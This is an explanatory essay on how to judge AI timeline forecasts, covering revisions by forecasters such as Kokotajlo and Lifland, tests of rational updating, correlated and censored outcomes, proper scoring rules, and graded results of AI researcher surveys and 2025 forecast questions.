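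A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless, arguing that a "first trial" has no clear meaning for AGI. The complaint is fair, and it concerns the input that matters most. The assumption of a constant chance seems to be a smaller problem. Davidson tried models in which AGI needs several steps in sequence, which makes early success very unlikely. After a few decades, the yearly chances of AGI in these models were within a factor of two of his, because the models include no assumption about how many steps are left.

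### Always thirty years away

Sceptics often say that human-level AI is always the same number of years away. Alexander calls one version of this claim Platt's law, after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasters tend to predict that transformative AI is about 30 years away. A date 30 years away is soon enough to interest an audience, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

A receding forecast date isn't a mistake in itself. Someone who gave a median forecast of 30 years in 1960, 1990 and 2020 could have believed throughout that human-level AI had a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year. Under that view, there was a 25% chance in 1960 that it would not arrive by 2020.

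The forecaster's other percentile dates can show whether a later date is consistent with the original forecast. Someone who gave a log-normal forecast with a ten-year median and the narrow spread in Legg's blog post should estimate about three more years when the median date passes. If they estimate ten more years, they have abandoned the original distribution and should explain why.

Alexander tested the complaint on the 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, that appeared in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers. The slip would be zero if researchers had kept their original dates, and six years if they had kept each milestone the same number of years away. The median slip was three years. The mean was only about one year, because three dates moved much earlier: publishable mathematical theorems by 29 years, the Putnam mathematics competition by 24 and a best-selling novel by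 14.

A three-year slip is weak evidence that researchers habitually push their forecasts back, since the forecast for anything that hadn't happened by 2022 should slip somewhat. The five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the second survey, according to Alexander's judges, are better evidence. Researchers had put them four to ten years away, about the same as other tasks that sounded moderately hard. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a kind of problem, and would choose the same number in any year.

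Only about 6% of those who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so these figures compare two mostly different groups rather than track individuals. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, did track individuals, matching 49 researchers' 2019 answers to the ones they had given in 2016. The group's 50% date for HLMI moved back 14 years, from 2062 to 2076, in a little over three years.

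The passage of time alone can't explain most of this shift. An exponential forecast with a median of 2062 gives about a 5% chance of arrival in the first three and a half years. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by then, the new median is the date by which the original forecast gave a 52% or 53% chance, which is only three or four years after 2062. The other ten years must come from a change of mind or from chance, and Zhang and colleagues found that the shift was not statistically significant in so small a group. The forecast from the full samples moved only from 2058 to 2060, although new respondents in 2019 were given a somewhat easier definition, which should have made their date earlier.

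Individual forecasters don't fit the complaint well either. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040, so the wait he predicted grew from 22 years to 41. In about 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Legg both predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which is now close. The researchers' median HLMI date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and the passage of time can't make a median earlier.

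### Time and news in two forecasters' records

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published enough forecasts for readers to work out how much of each change could be due to the passage of time. The AI Futures Project collected their AGI medians up to January 2026, and Kokotajlo and colleagues reported the change in April.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
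| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 (early 2022) | About 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Forecasters need a reason other than the passage of time to move a median earlier. In 2022 Lifland said he had badly underestimated progress on a benchmark of school competition mathematics and another of general knowledge. In April 2026 he and Kokotajlo both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, although three months of waiting should have made them slightly later. New measurements suggested that the length of coding tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had assumed.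 Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, and he lowered his estimate of what an automated coder would need to be able to do.

The moves to later dates are harder to break down by cause. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 to December 2030, a shift of about three and a half years if 2027 means the middle of the year. An exponential forecast would have moved by one year. Kokotajlo attributed the start of the change mainly to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between passing benchmarks and doing real work. He said that a slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of training a model, had probably shaped his intuitions too.

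In 2025, Lifland moved his forecast to later dates partly because the group corrected its model and then used a new one. Forecasters can also revise because they find an error in their reasoning, even if no time has passed and AI progress has matched their expectations. This is a good reason to revise, but anyone judging the forecast should record it separately from news about AI, because it suggests that the earlier date was wrong even on the evidence available then.

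The largest recent revision came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, meaning an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought it likely to arrive in 2027. They also gave chances from 35% to 65% that TED-AI, the group's standard for AGI, would arrive before 2028, so the most confident of them now had a median no later than 2027. The passage of time could not have contributed to this shift toward earlier dates.

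### Did people then update too fast?

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that they did. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but changed his mind after looking at what they implied. His strongest point for anyone forecasting human-level AI is that METR measured the automation of AI research. Sceptics mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that is superhuman at research to one that is superhuman at nearly everything, because the data for other fields may be slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence about that step.

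Tadepalli also doubted that AI had caused most of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which would also speed up progress. Explanations that credited AI with nearly all of the acceleration, including his own earlier one, relied on AI making each researcher about seven times as fast. By his calculation, a company with that speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, though he expected the true figure to be higher.

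In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the revisions but thought people should have made many of them months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal pace. He also worried that some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Tadepalli found it suspicious that people's updates were so asymmetric. A run of revisions in one direction can be legitimate if most of the news supported them. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. But if forecasters could have predicted the direction of their next revision, they should have made it already.

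### Testing a forecaster's changes of mind

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this principle into a test that doesn't require the judge to know what the right forecast was. They measure two things about a series of probabilities for one event:

- movement, the sum of the squared changes from each probability to the next
- uncertainty, p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50% and zero when the outcome is certain

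If someone updates correctly, the total movement in their forecast (the sum of the squared changes in probability) should on average equal the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is the probability times one minus the probability. For example, a person watching two coin tosses wants to know whether both will be heads. The chance starts at 25%, so uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to zero and movement is 1/16. Average movement is therefore 3/16, which equals the fall in uncertainty because uncertainty ends at zero.

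Forecasters who overreact to news, or forget what they knew, tend to move their forecasts more than this. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% too much movement on average. People who moved their forecasts a lot on one question also tended to do so on others.

Suppose a forecaster's successive chances of human-level AI by the end of 2035 are 50%, 70%, 45%, 60% and 80%. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.0625, 0.0225 and 0.04, so movement, which is their sum, is 0.165. Uncertainty, which is the chance multiplied by one minus the chance, falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Movement is therefore 83% larger than the 0.09 fall in uncertainty.

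This proves very little, because the two quantities need to match only on average. A careful forecaster can receive good news, then bad news, then good news again. For a single series that starts at 50% and runs until the outcome is known, Augenblick and Rabin's cutoff for rejecting correct updating with 95% confidence is a movement of 2.69, which would take thirty swings of 30 percentage points each. They suspect that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31, which would still take fifteen. A single series with too little movement can never fail the test, since the forecaster may have received no news.

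The test also can't show whether people overreacted in November 2026, because a single jump from 50% to any other probability always produces movement equal to the fall in uncertainty. For a jump from 50% to 80%, for example, both are 0.09. Adding up the revisions of many forecasters wouldn't help much, because they were all responding to the same report.

The published medians can't be used in the test because it requires probabilities, which have a fixed scale from 0 to 1, whereas a three-year change in a date may be large for one forecaster and trivial for another. Augenblick and Rabin proved that even a series of *average* values can swing wildly and still be rational if the possible outcomes are far enough apart. Median dates pose a further problem because they should move later with each year that human-level AI doesn't arrive. For their revisions to be testable, forecasters would have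 to report the probability of arrival by the same date each time, and do the same for many other events.

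## Scoring many forecasts when the event has not happened

One missed median is weak evidence about a forecaster, but a long record should be much better. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives median dates for ten unrelated events, about five of the events should happen by their dates, and there is about a 98% chance that between two and eight will. The chance that none will is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so ten misses would be a strong sign that a forecaster's dates are too early.

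Many people have forecast human-level AI by dates that have now passed, and none of them has scored a hit. This record is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it looks, because all the forecasts are about the same event and nobody can score a hit until it happens.

### Ten forecasters and one outcome

Suppose ten people each give a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by the end of 2030, and it doesn't. All ten forecasts were about the same event, so by the forecasters' own estimates the chance that all ten medians would miss was 50%. It would have been 1 in 1,024 if the forecasts had been about ten independent events. Using forecasts with different median dates doesn't make the misses much more independent. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2030, it had not arrived by 2020 either, so a 2020 median and a 2030 median both miss because of the same outcome.

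Forecasts of separate milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, supply more outcomes, but these are not independent. A general advance in AI would bring many milestones forward together, and a shortage of computing power would delay many together. Statisticians have the same problem with students who share a class. Suppose each of n outcomes has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then:

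σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent outcomes, the variance of the average is σ² divided by their number. So the n correlated outcomes are worth as much as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The divisor is called the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* explains how researchers use it to work out how many more students they need if they assign whole groups to a teaching method instead of individuals. When ρ is 1, as when ten people forecast one event, the effective number is 1 however large n is.

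The surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 had 32 milestones in common. Their effective number depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between milestones | Effective number of independent milestones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 |

Any figure for the correlation between AI milestones is a guess. Correlations in educational research are mostly between 0 and 0.2, but 0.3 seems reasonable here because AI milestones depend on the same few technical advances. At that correlation, even a thousand milestones would provide only about as much information as 3.3 independent ones.

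Correlation between milestones makes calibration hard to test. Suppose only 7 of the 32 milestones arrived by their median dates. If the milestones were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see 7 or fewer arrive about once in a thousand tries. At a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the hit rate rises from 9 to 28 percentage points, so a hit rate of 22% is only one standard error below the expected 50% and would be no reason to think the forecaster is badly calibrated.

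### Why every settled forecast has failed

The arrival date of human-level AI is right-censored, which Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, defines as knowing only that an event had not happened up to a certain time. Medical studies produce the same kind of data when some patients are still alive at the end, because researchers know only that those patients lived at least that long.

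Censoring distorts any list of settled forecasts. Suppose ten people give median dates for human-level AI, spaced five years apart from the end of 2010 to the end of 2055, and it arrives in 2033.

| List compiled at the end of | Misses | Hits | Pending | Share of settled forecasts that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 100% |
| 2026 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| 2032 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
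| 2033 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% |

As a group, these ten were well calibrated, since half of their medians were too early and half too late. But before 2033, the failure rate among medians whose dates had passed would have been 100%. Before any invention arrives, every forecast of its date has either failed or is still pending, so we can't use the failure rate to judge whether the invention is a day or a century away.

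The failed predictions are also unrepresentative of what people predicted. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* illustrates this with people who always divide their predictions between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. Suppose they make one prediction of each length in 1980, 1990 and 2000. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Someone who read only the failed predictions would think these people had been more optimistic than they were.

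In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. AI Impacts objected to concluding from this that current predictions will fail too, because failed predictions are disproportionately short. If the whole collection still looks like the failures, recent forecasters must have made fewer long predictions than earlier forecasters did, so the resemblance is a sign that the two groups of forecasters differ.

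AI Impacts also compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found them similar. If the earlier methods were bad, this counts somewhat against current forecasters, but not decisively, because a reasonable forecast can look much the same years later, as an exponential one does. The objection also doesn't affect the comparison between experts and non-experts.

### The archive of failures

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, which lists Good's forecast as falsified, shows both censoring and a separate problem of selection. Patrick Grady created the archive, according to the Living Library. Its preface describes the purpose as "neither ridicule nor vindication", and it includes forecasts whose dates are still ahead. In late October 2026, 17 of the 18 earliest entries were closed. The exception was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 case for superhuman AI by 2033.

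Under the rules in the archive's *Methodology & scope*, an entry is closed if its date has passed and the prediction has failed or its maker has retracted it, and open if its date is still ahead. The rules have no category for a prediction that came true. This makes no difference yet for forecasts of AGI, because none could have come true. But the archive also covers predictions about doctors, radiologists and self-driving cars, and some predictions of that sort succeed. A list with no category for successes can't be used to estimate how often such predictions fail.

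AGIRecord went further with Legg's 2011 forecast. Its page mistook his 10% date for his prediction and closed the forecast because "the lower tail he flagged as plausible" had passed without human-level AI. A calibrated forecaster's 10% dates should pass without the event nine times in ten. By the archive's reasoning, all nine would be failures, and a forecaster could avoid them only by giving early arrival no chance. By late October the list no longer had an entry for Legg's 2011 forecast, so the archive may have accepted this point.

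Some of the older entries are doubtful for other reasons. The archive includes a 1970 quotation, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that Minsky had vehemently denied saying this and later called the quotation "made up". Simon did write that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that require dealing flexibly with rough physical surroundings.

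AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is fairer because it records hits. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven forecasts, one as a hit. But the six still open include two about human-level AI or AGI, from the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis. Until such a system arrives, those two can only be scored as misses or stay open.

### What the sceptic can still argue

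A better sceptical argument than counting failures is that forecasters who miss a date often pick a later one without reconsidering how they reached the first. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post from late 2025, compares them to Elon Musk, who by its account had predicted every year for about seven years that Teslas would drive themselves within roughly a year. The post cites the Metaculus forecast for AGI, which slipped from 2030 to 2033 during 2025, and the later dates that followed *AI 2027*.

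The author accepts that there is nothing wrong with moving a date, but admits that it is hard to tell when a sensible adjustment becomes the same mistake repeated. They advise treating repeated postponement as a reason to rethink the question from the beginning. A footnote extends the Metaculus slippage until the forecast reaches 2057, which the author concedes is ridiculous. The actual Metaculus forecast has since moved back to 2030.

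Repeated postponement is stronger evidence than a list of failures, because each forecast reissued after a miss covers new years, so the probabilities of the misses multiply. If Musk had meant a 50% chance each time, seven misses in a row would have had a 1 in 128 chance by his own forecasts. He gave no probabilities, so the figure only illustrates the method. But it shows how one person can build up a bad record on a single event over seven years, which seven people forecasting it at the same time can't do.

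We can apply this to the whole history of the field. Suppose that for 67 years, from the start of 1960 to the end of 2026, someone always said that the median wait for human-level AI was another m years, with a constant hazard rate.

| Median wait, repeated throughout | Chance the forecasts gave to 67 years without arrival | Most the wait can count against them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1% | 104 to 1 |
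| 20 years | 10% | 10 to 1 |
| 30 years | 21% | 5 to 1 |

The long wait counts heavily against anyone who always said ten years, but much less against anyone who always said thirty. Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions of 15 to 25 years were the most common, so the middle row is closest to the typical prediction.

Even 10 to 1 is probably too harsh on the field as a whole, because experts did not say "twenty years" throughout. Muehlhauser found that the worst optimism lasted from 1956 to about 1973, after which few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial "expert systems", programs that did narrow specialist jobs. AI Impacts similarly found that all six pre-1980 public predictions in its collection predicted a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which had less than a 2% chance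 of happening if they came from the same distribution as the rest.

There is still a fairly good case that public forecasters in the field's early decades were too optimistic, and a strong case against anyone who keeps promising AI within a few years. Neither conclusion automatically applies to other forecasters. About 70% of the forecasts Muehlhauser looked at came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The failures are therefore evidence about only a few ways of thinking about the question. They count most against a forecaster today who still reasons in one of those ways, and much less against one who relies on evidence that didn't exist then.

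### A fair way to count

A fair count needs a rule that treats hits and misses alike:

- Choose the forecasts by who made them and when, without looking at how they turned out.
- Fix a cut-off date.
- Include every forecast whose median date falls on or before the cut-off, and count a hit only if the event happened by that median date.
- Leave out every forecast whose median date is later, even if the event has already happened.

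The score should include only forecasts whose median dates have passed, even if some later milestones have already happened. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives median dates for twenty unrelated milestones, ten before the cut-off and ten after it. Five of the earlier ten arrived by their dates, and three of the later ten have already happened. Counting only the earlier ten gives a score of 5 out of 10. Adding the three early arrivals would make it 8 out of 13, or 62%, and the forecaster would look too cautious. A later forecast can become a hit at any time, but it can't become a miss until its date passes, so counting forecasts as soon as they are settled includes the early hits before the misses that would balance them.

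For human-level AI, the rule still produces only misses until the event happens. A judge should count those misses as one outcome and look for evidence of calibration in forecasts of other events. A complete published list of the forecaster's predictions also helps. State of AI, for example, lists its hits and partial successes alongside its misses.

### Three scores for an unfinished wait

A count of hits leaves out how confident forecasters were and how far their dates were from the outcome. Three common scores account for both, and all three are "proper", meaning forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe.

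Suppose two forecasters both give exponential forecasts for the arrival of human-level AI, one with a median wait of five years and the other with a median of twenty. Ten years later, it has not arrived. The five-year forecaster had given it a 75% chance of arriving by then, and the twenty-year forecaster had given it 29%.

If human-level AI has not arrived within ten years, the Brier score is the square of the probability given to arrival, so the five-year forecaster scores 0.75², or 0.56, and the twenty-year forecaster scores 0.29², or 0.09. Later events can't change these scores, because the question covered only those ten years. The scores don't measure the accuracy of the rest of either forecast.

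The quantile score, also called the pinball score, grades a percentile date in years. If a forecaster gives a chance α that the event happens by date q, and it happens at date t, the score is:

- α × (t − q) if the event comes after q
- (1 − α) × (q − t) if it comes before q

For a median, the score is half the distance between the forecast date and the actual one. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, adapt the score to an event that has not happened by the cut-off. They treat any forecast or actual date after the cut-off as the cut-off itself. With a cut-off at ten years, the five-year forecaster scores 0.5 × (10 − 5), or 2.5, and the twenty-year forecaster scores 0.

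This score is also fairer to Legg's 10% date. At the end of 2026, eight years after the end of 2018, the penalty for that date was 0.1 × 8, or 0.8. If 2018 had been his 90% date, the penalty would have been 7.2. His median of 2028 had no penalty yet.

The third score adapts the log score to censored data. Jonkers and colleagues censor the forecast in the same way as the outcome, by combining all the probability a forecaster gave to dates after the cut-off into a single probability of "not yet", the survival probability S. If the event has not happened by the cut-off, the penalty is −log₂ S. If it has, the penalty uses the probability density the forecaster gave to the actual date. The five-year forecaster gave "not yet" a 25% chance and scores 2 bits, while the twenty-year forecaster gave it 71% and scores 0.5 bits.

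Now suppose that human-level AI arrives two years later, twelve years after the forecasts. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Score | Five-year forecaster, no arrival after 10 years | Twenty-year forecaster, no arrival after 10 years | Five-year forecaster, arrival at 12 years | Twenty-year forecaster, arrival at 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, for arrival within 10 years | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
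| Quantile, for the median | 2.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Censored log score, in bits | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

Until AI arrives in year twelve, the twenty-year forecaster is ahead on every score. The five-year forecaster then moves slightly ahead on two of them, because five is closer to twelve than twenty is. The early scores were correct given what anyone knew at the time, but they could not include a penalty for dates that were too late.

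For the same reason, someone who says that human-level AI will never arrive gets a perfect 0 on all three scores for as long as it doesn't. If it does arrive, their censored log score becomes infinitely bad, so their lead before then is real but provisional evidence.

The censored log score also gives the same score to two forecasts that assigned the same chance to "not yet" at the cut-off, even if one predicted AI the following year and the other a century later. The method assumes that the cut-off is unrelated to the timing of the event, apart from any link explained by the forecasters' shared information. A judge who decides to publish scores because AI suddenly seems close or far away breaks this assumption, but can avoid the problem by fixing the date in advance.

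No scoring rule can make up for missing outcomes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, found that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". They add that a good record on precise, short-range questions, such as whether a model will pass 90% on some benchmark next year, may not mean a forecaster will be accurate on a long-range question about general intelligence. There is also no evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the subject, relative to superforecasters, who know how to forecast.

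Sarma and colleagues recommend supporting forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, and comparing the predictions of influential models with outcomes as they come in. This would help if the organisers choose milestones that don't all depend on the same advance. With a correlation of 0.3 between milestones, fifty of them would provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones, compared with about fourteen at a correlation of 0.05.

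## What scored AI forecasts show so far

The median date from the oldest known survey about human-level AI has already passed. In that 1972 survey, which provided a comparison for Good's forecast, 67 computer scientists estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. The AI researcher Donald Michie published their answers in 1973. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, knew of no other survey on the question from the next three decades.

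*Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a follow-up to Armstrong and Sotala's study of AI predictions, lists 63 answers:

| Years until human-level AI | Respondents | Year the answer points to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1977 |
| 10 | 1 | 1982 |
| 20 | 16 | 1992 |
| 50 | 20 | 2022 |
| More than 50 | 26 | After 2022 |

The median answer, the 32nd of 63, was 50 years, which gives 2022. None of the listed answers includes a probability, so this is the median of 63 single guesses, and perhaps nobody gave human-level AI a 50% chance by that year. Even if we treat 2022 as a median forecast, its passing shows very little. An exponential forecast with a 50-year median would have given a 47% chance of no human-level AI by the end of 2026, and a log-normal one with the same median and a spread of 0.36 would have given about 40%.

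The answer options were coarse, and Grace points out that people who meant 35 years may have rounded up to 50, in which case the true median could be as early as about 2007. The poll also set no test for "adult human level". If Agüera y Arcas is right that AI became general with the first large language models, the respondents' median was off by only a few years.

The poll is better evidence against the claim that early AI experts were always absurdly optimistic. Grace notes that its median respondent expected a longer wait for human-level AI than the median in almost all later surveys, which was mostly thirty to forty years. She knew of only eleven other predictions from before 1980, mainly from people who had chosen to speak publicly. The follow-up post suggests that such people are more optimistic than their colleagues, though it calls the poll a single data point. AI Impacts' *Michie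 Survey* adds that little is known about how the poll was conducted, including whether Michie ran it himself.

Few of the dates forecast in later surveys have passed. In a 2009 survey at a conference on AGI, listed in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, 21 people gave 10%, 50% and 90% dates of 2020, 2040 and 2075. Only the 10% date has passed, so the survey can barely be scored yet. To score more outcomes, we have to use forecasts of lesser achievements.

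### The 2016 milestones

In February 2023, six and a half years after the 2016 survey of AI researchers, Levermore (2023) graded the researchers' forecasts for the 32 milestones. The survey had asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. To allow for that year, Levermore compared what AI had publicly done by February 2023 with the probabilities the researchers had given that each task would be feasible within five and a half years of the survey.

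He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The experts had expected about 9, which he calculated by estimating a probability for each milestone from its 10%, 50% and 90% dates and adding up the probabilities. The experts' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything.

Levermore then tested whether faster or slower forecasts would have scored better. Multiplying every forecast wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29, so the experts had the overall pace about right. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts also knew which areas would advance fastest.

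A simpler comparison makes that second conclusion look weaker. Someone who knew only that the experts expected 9 of the 32 milestones to be reached, and gave each one a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts' 0.21. Levermore thinks he made the experts' score 5–10% worse by rounding their probabilities down, so their real score may be 0.19 or 0.20. Even then, their knowledge of which milestones would come first improved it only a little.

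Alexander graded the same forecasts in 2023 and counted six milestones reached before their median dates and six reached after, a result he called "just right". This count has the flaw described in the previous section. All six early milestones had medians in 2026 and counted as early as soon as they happened, while other milestones with 2026 medians could not yet count as late.

Eleven of the milestones in his table had median dates in 2023 or earlier. AI reached two of them by the median date, winning at poker in 2019 and writing a high school history essay in 2023. It reached three more within about a year after the median date: grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting very long lists and answering simple factual questions. It had not reached the other six, which were translation, telephone banking, folding laundry and three kinds of video game.

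The score is 2 out of 11, or 5 out of 11 with a year's grace. Allowing the extra year seems fairer, because a task that AI first did in 2022 was probably already "feasible" in 2021. Five out of 11 is about what a calibrated forecaster should expect. But the result depends on a few close rulings. For example, Levermore had decided in February 2023 that AI could not yet write the history essay to a high enough standard.

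By the end of 2026, 28 of the 32 medians have passed. Alexander's 2023 table settles 17 of them:

| Median date | Milestones | Reached by the median date | Reached about a year late or less | Missed by more | Needs a new ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024–2026 | 17 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 28 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The eleven milestones that need a new ruling include reading a passage aloud as well as a person, assembling any Lego set, beating the best human runners over 5 km and writing a Top 40 song. With a year's grace, the final score will be between 11 and 22 out of 28. A perfectly calibrated group would expect 14, which would be the score if AI had reached exactly three of the eleven.

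A count of either 11 or 22 would not show that the experts were badly calibrated. If the correlation between milestones is 0.3, the standard error for 28 milestones is about 28 percentage points, or eight milestones, so both counts are within about one standard error of the 14 expected from well-calibrated median forecasts.

### The same questions in 2022

When AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022, the forecasts looked much less accurate. Alexander found that nine milestones were reached before their new median dates and none after. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

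No milestone could have been late yet, because the earliest median in the 2022 survey was 2024 and Alexander was writing in 2023. The nine early milestones are also not fully independent. Three had happened before the survey, so respondents were wrong about what AI could already do. ChatGPT achieved another five, so those are close to a single outcome. The ninth was the history essay.

The result is milder if we count only the six medians that had passed by the end of 2026. AI had reached four of those milestones by 2023. In Alexander's grading, it had not reached the other two, beating the best humans at *Angry Birds* and at *StarCraft*. Four or more out of six would not be unusual for a calibrated forecaster. But this count ignores how early the milestones came, which is the main evidence against the 2022 respondents. If a forecast gives a milestone less than a 10% chance of happening so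 soon and it happens anyway, the outcome can count more than 10 to 1 against the forecast.

The good result from 2016 looks partly lucky when compared with the 2022 survey. Both groups expected AI to need about five to ten years for moderately hard tasks, which was roughly correct in 2016 but much too long for some tasks in 2022. Alexander also found that the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach the milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. This fits the 2016 result, where distinguishing between milestones improved the experts' forecasts only slightly.

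### The mathematics forecast

The largest known error in forecasting a milestone concerns mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Each of the seven carries a million-dollar prize from a foundation. An OpenAI model solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Claude and Levent Alpoge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz reported in November.

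The median was therefore about 28 years too late. An exponential forecast with a median of 2054 would have given about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. The early arrival can therefore be evidence of up to 25 to 1 against such a forecast, which is much stronger than the evidence a median date can ever provide by passing without the event.

Other forecasters did somewhat better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Sarma and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts on the LEAP panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040. This was an easier target, since help from AI was enough. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter putting the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less.

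Todd had given the breakthrough a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, which earns him a penalty of 3.8 bits on the log score. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected the breakthrough, and he predicted it in July 2025. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

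The 2016 survey included a related milestone, proving new theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, with a median forecast of 2066. In the 2022 survey, the median was 2037. AI can now prove such theorems, but Levermore labels the milestone "Prove and generate top theorems", and solving problems that people have posed doesn't show whether AI can also come up with the theorems.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

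Shorter-range forecasts have been more accurate on average, though their errors also lean towards underestimating progress. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI graded the answers. The respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

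| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (a human baseline scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
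| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers and technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

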